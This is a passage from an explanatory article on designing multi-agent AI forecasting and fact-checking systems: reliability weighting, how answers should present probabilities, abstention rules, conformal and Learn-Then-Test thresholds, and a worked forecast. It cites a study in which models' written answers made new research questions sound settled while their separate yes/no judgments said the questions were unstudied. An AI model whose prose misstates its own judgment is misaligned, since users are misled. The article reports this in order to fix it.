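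Nobody knows the agents' reliabilities in advance. Papamarkou and colleagues propose learning them from logs of past messages and outcomes, which takes a lot of data. Suppose a reviewer approved 30 of 40 programs that worked and 10 of 40 that didn't. The estimated likelihood ratio for an approval is 3, but its 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 5.3. One approval could therefore raise a 0.50 probability that a program works to anywhere from 0.63 to 0.84.

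The paper's suggested formula gives an agent less weight as its total log loss on past tasks grows. An agent that the system consults often will have a larger total than one it rarely consults, even if the first agent's judgments are better, so the designer should use the average loss per task instead.

*Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (2026) shows that a system can learn which agents to rely on as it works. The system treats the choice of agent as a repeated gamble with unknown odds and adjusts after each result. It beat standard methods in synthetic and partly synthetic tests, including some where conditions changed. However, it needs feedback on whether each result was good, which may take months for a forecast.

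Scoring each agent's reliability separately also can't show whether two good agents make the same mistakes. Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge that correlated messages can make the orchestrator overconfident, and recommend giving them less weight and pooling them cautiously. They offer their examples as starting points, not as tested systems. The proposal is most attractive where outcomes arrive quickly, as they do with software tests.

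### What the final answer should contain

The system should first show the user the official pooled probability, with any sharpening already applied. It should not show a second number that looks like a competing estimate.

Three further facts help the user judge that figure:

- The spread of the first-round forecasts shows how much the agents disagreed before any discussion. The answer should describe it as disagreement, because users may otherwise read it as a margin of error.
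- The effective number of agents discourages users from treating three agreeing agents as three separate confirmations.
- The track record shows how often the system was right on similar questions when it gave similar probabilities.

The designer should define "similar" before looking at the results, for example by topic, time horizon and range of probability. The answer should give the count as well as the percentage. A record of 4 out of 5 is 80%, but it is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 99%.

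The wording then has to match the number. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) shows how far apart they can be. Models were asked whether anyone had already studied 40 questions taken from newly accepted research papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied when it had to answer yes or no, but its ordinary answers said so plainly for only 8%. Most of the other answers described related work in a way that made the question sound largely settled. The gap between these two rates was 30 to 90 percentage points for all six leading systems in the study.

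The wording here was too hesitant, but rewritten summaries are usually too confident. A general instruction to hedge more, or to hedge less, can't fix both problems.

Asking the models to state their judgment first raised the share of clear answers only from 52% to 63% when all six systems worked from the same papers, because later paragraphs still undercut the opening. Zyskind had more success with a program that filled in a template with the model's separate judgment, followed by what the closest paper had left unanswered, based on the model's own check of that paper. This raised Astra's share of clear answers from 8% to 95%. The increase is partly due to the template itself, which states the judgment outright. Tests with AI models as readers gave mixed results.

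A forecasting system can do the same by having a program insert the probability and a fixed phrase for that range, such as "probably" for 0.70 to 0.90, while an agent writes only the explanation. The developer can then remove the number and ask a fresh agent what probability the text suggests. If the agent answers 0.60 when the number removed was 0.88, the explanation needs rewriting.

### When to abstain or ask a person

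A system that must act on its answer, or state it as fact, needs a rule for when to withhold that answer. If a wrong answer is 10 times as bad as asking a person, and the person would get it right, the system should refer any question it has more than a 10% chance of getting wrong. This rule works only if the system's estimate of that chance is calibrated.

Low confidence isn't always a reason to refer a question to a person. If the chance of a rate cut is 60%, a person may not know any better, and 60% is a good answer. Referral makes more sense when the person has extra information or the authority to decide. It also makes sense when the agents have read the question differently, when a decisive source is missing, or when the system has no track record on similar questions.

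### Thresholds with statistical guarantees

A designer can also use data to choose a cut-off that limits the error rate. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, does this by producing a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

Suppose the panel has answered 99 questions whose correct answers are known. For each one, the designer calculates 1 minus the probability the panel assigned to the correct answer. For 90% coverage, the designer sorts the results and takes the 90th smallest. If that is 0.75, then on the next question the system keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.25. Probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 leave one answer, while 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 leave two.

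The guarantee comes from ranking. If the new question is drawn in the same way as the old ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the first 90. *Conformal Prediction for Complex Fact-Checking with Large Language Models* applied the approach to more than 10,000 claims checked by PolitiFact, using the site's verdicts as the possible answers.

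A system could answer when only one option remains and refer the question otherwise. A user who receives only those answers needs to know how often they are right. The 90% is an average over all questions, so the single-answer cases may be right less often.

A method called Learn-Then-Test can control that error rate directly. It works as follows:

1. The designer sets a limit, such as 2% wrong among the answers the system accepts, and lists some possible confidence thresholds.
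2. For each threshold, the designer counts the accepted answers and the errors among them on questions with known answers.
3. A statistical test asks how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were above the limit.
4. The designer corrects for having tried several thresholds and chooses the one that accepts the most answers while still passing.

Verifying a strict limit on the error rate takes a lot of data. Showing at the 5% significance level that a threshold keeps the error rate below 2% requires 149 accepted answers with no errors, or 236 with one. If the designer tries ten thresholds and uses the simplest correction for multiple tests, the number required with no errors rises to 263. Finding 2 errors in 100 accepted answers is far too little evidence to show that the rate is below 2%.

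*Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) combines this method with a penalty for disagreement. The system lowers its confidence in a claim when the agents' factual judgments differ, then uses Learn-Then-Test to set the threshold. With a 2% limit on false discoveries, it accepted 71.7% of the claims it should accept (its recall), compared with 47.4% for simpler methods. The penalty improves the ranking of claims, so more good ones clear the threshold at the same level of risk.

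The penalty can't detect a mistake that all the agents share, because they don't disagree about it. But if such mistakes occur in the calibration questions, they count as accepted errors, and the designer has to choose a stricter threshold.

That protection fails when new questions produce more shared mistakes than the old ones. Suppose 90% of the accepted answers in the calibration set were on routine topics, and 1% of those were wrong. The other 10% were on difficult topics, and 11% of those were wrong. The overall error rate was 2%. If users start asking harder questions, so that half the accepted answers are on difficult topics, the error rate rises to 6%, although neither the agents nor the threshold has changed. A new model, prompt or search tool can also break the guarantee.

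The guarantee also depends on the checker that marks the answers. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested a system that either acts or abstains, with a limit of 30% on its error rate. When the researchers flipped 20% of the checker's verdicts at random, the measured error rate stayed below the limit, but the system acted on only 35.0% of cases, down from 59.8%. A checker with the same blind spots as the agents would instead mark their shared errors as correct, and the system would act too often.

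The designer should keep checking a random sample of accepted answers, with separate counts for each main topic, and refer more questions to people while fitting a new threshold. These methods suit claims that someone can check. They can't produce a 2% error rate on forecasts of events that are really 80% likely, because about one in five of those events won't happen, however good the panel is.

### The three agents' answer

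Suppose the three agents from the first section were forecasting a rate cut at the March meeting, and such meetings end in a cut about half the time. If the correlation between the agents is 0.6, their sharpened probability is 0.88, as calculated earlier. The system could write:

> The bank will probably cut its main interest rate at the March meeting, with an estimated chance of 88%. Three AI agents researched the question separately and put the chance at 70%, 80% and 90% before seeing one another's work. All three used the February inflation figures, which were lower than expected. One also relied on the minutes of the January meeting, and another on a recent speech by the bank's governor. The estimate is higher than the agents' average because some of their evidence was separate, but they count as only about 1.4 independent agents because they shared sources and tend to make similar mistakes.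 On 80 earlier economic questions where this system gave a chance close to 88%, the event happened 69 times (86%). The main reason for doubt is that wages are still rising quickly.

A program fills in all the figures from the stored records, and an agent writes only the sentences about the evidence. If a user has asked the system to act on the forecast only when the chance is above 90%, the system should send the user this answer and wait for a decision. After the meeting, the system adds the outcome to the record, so the next answer can report 81 earlier questions.
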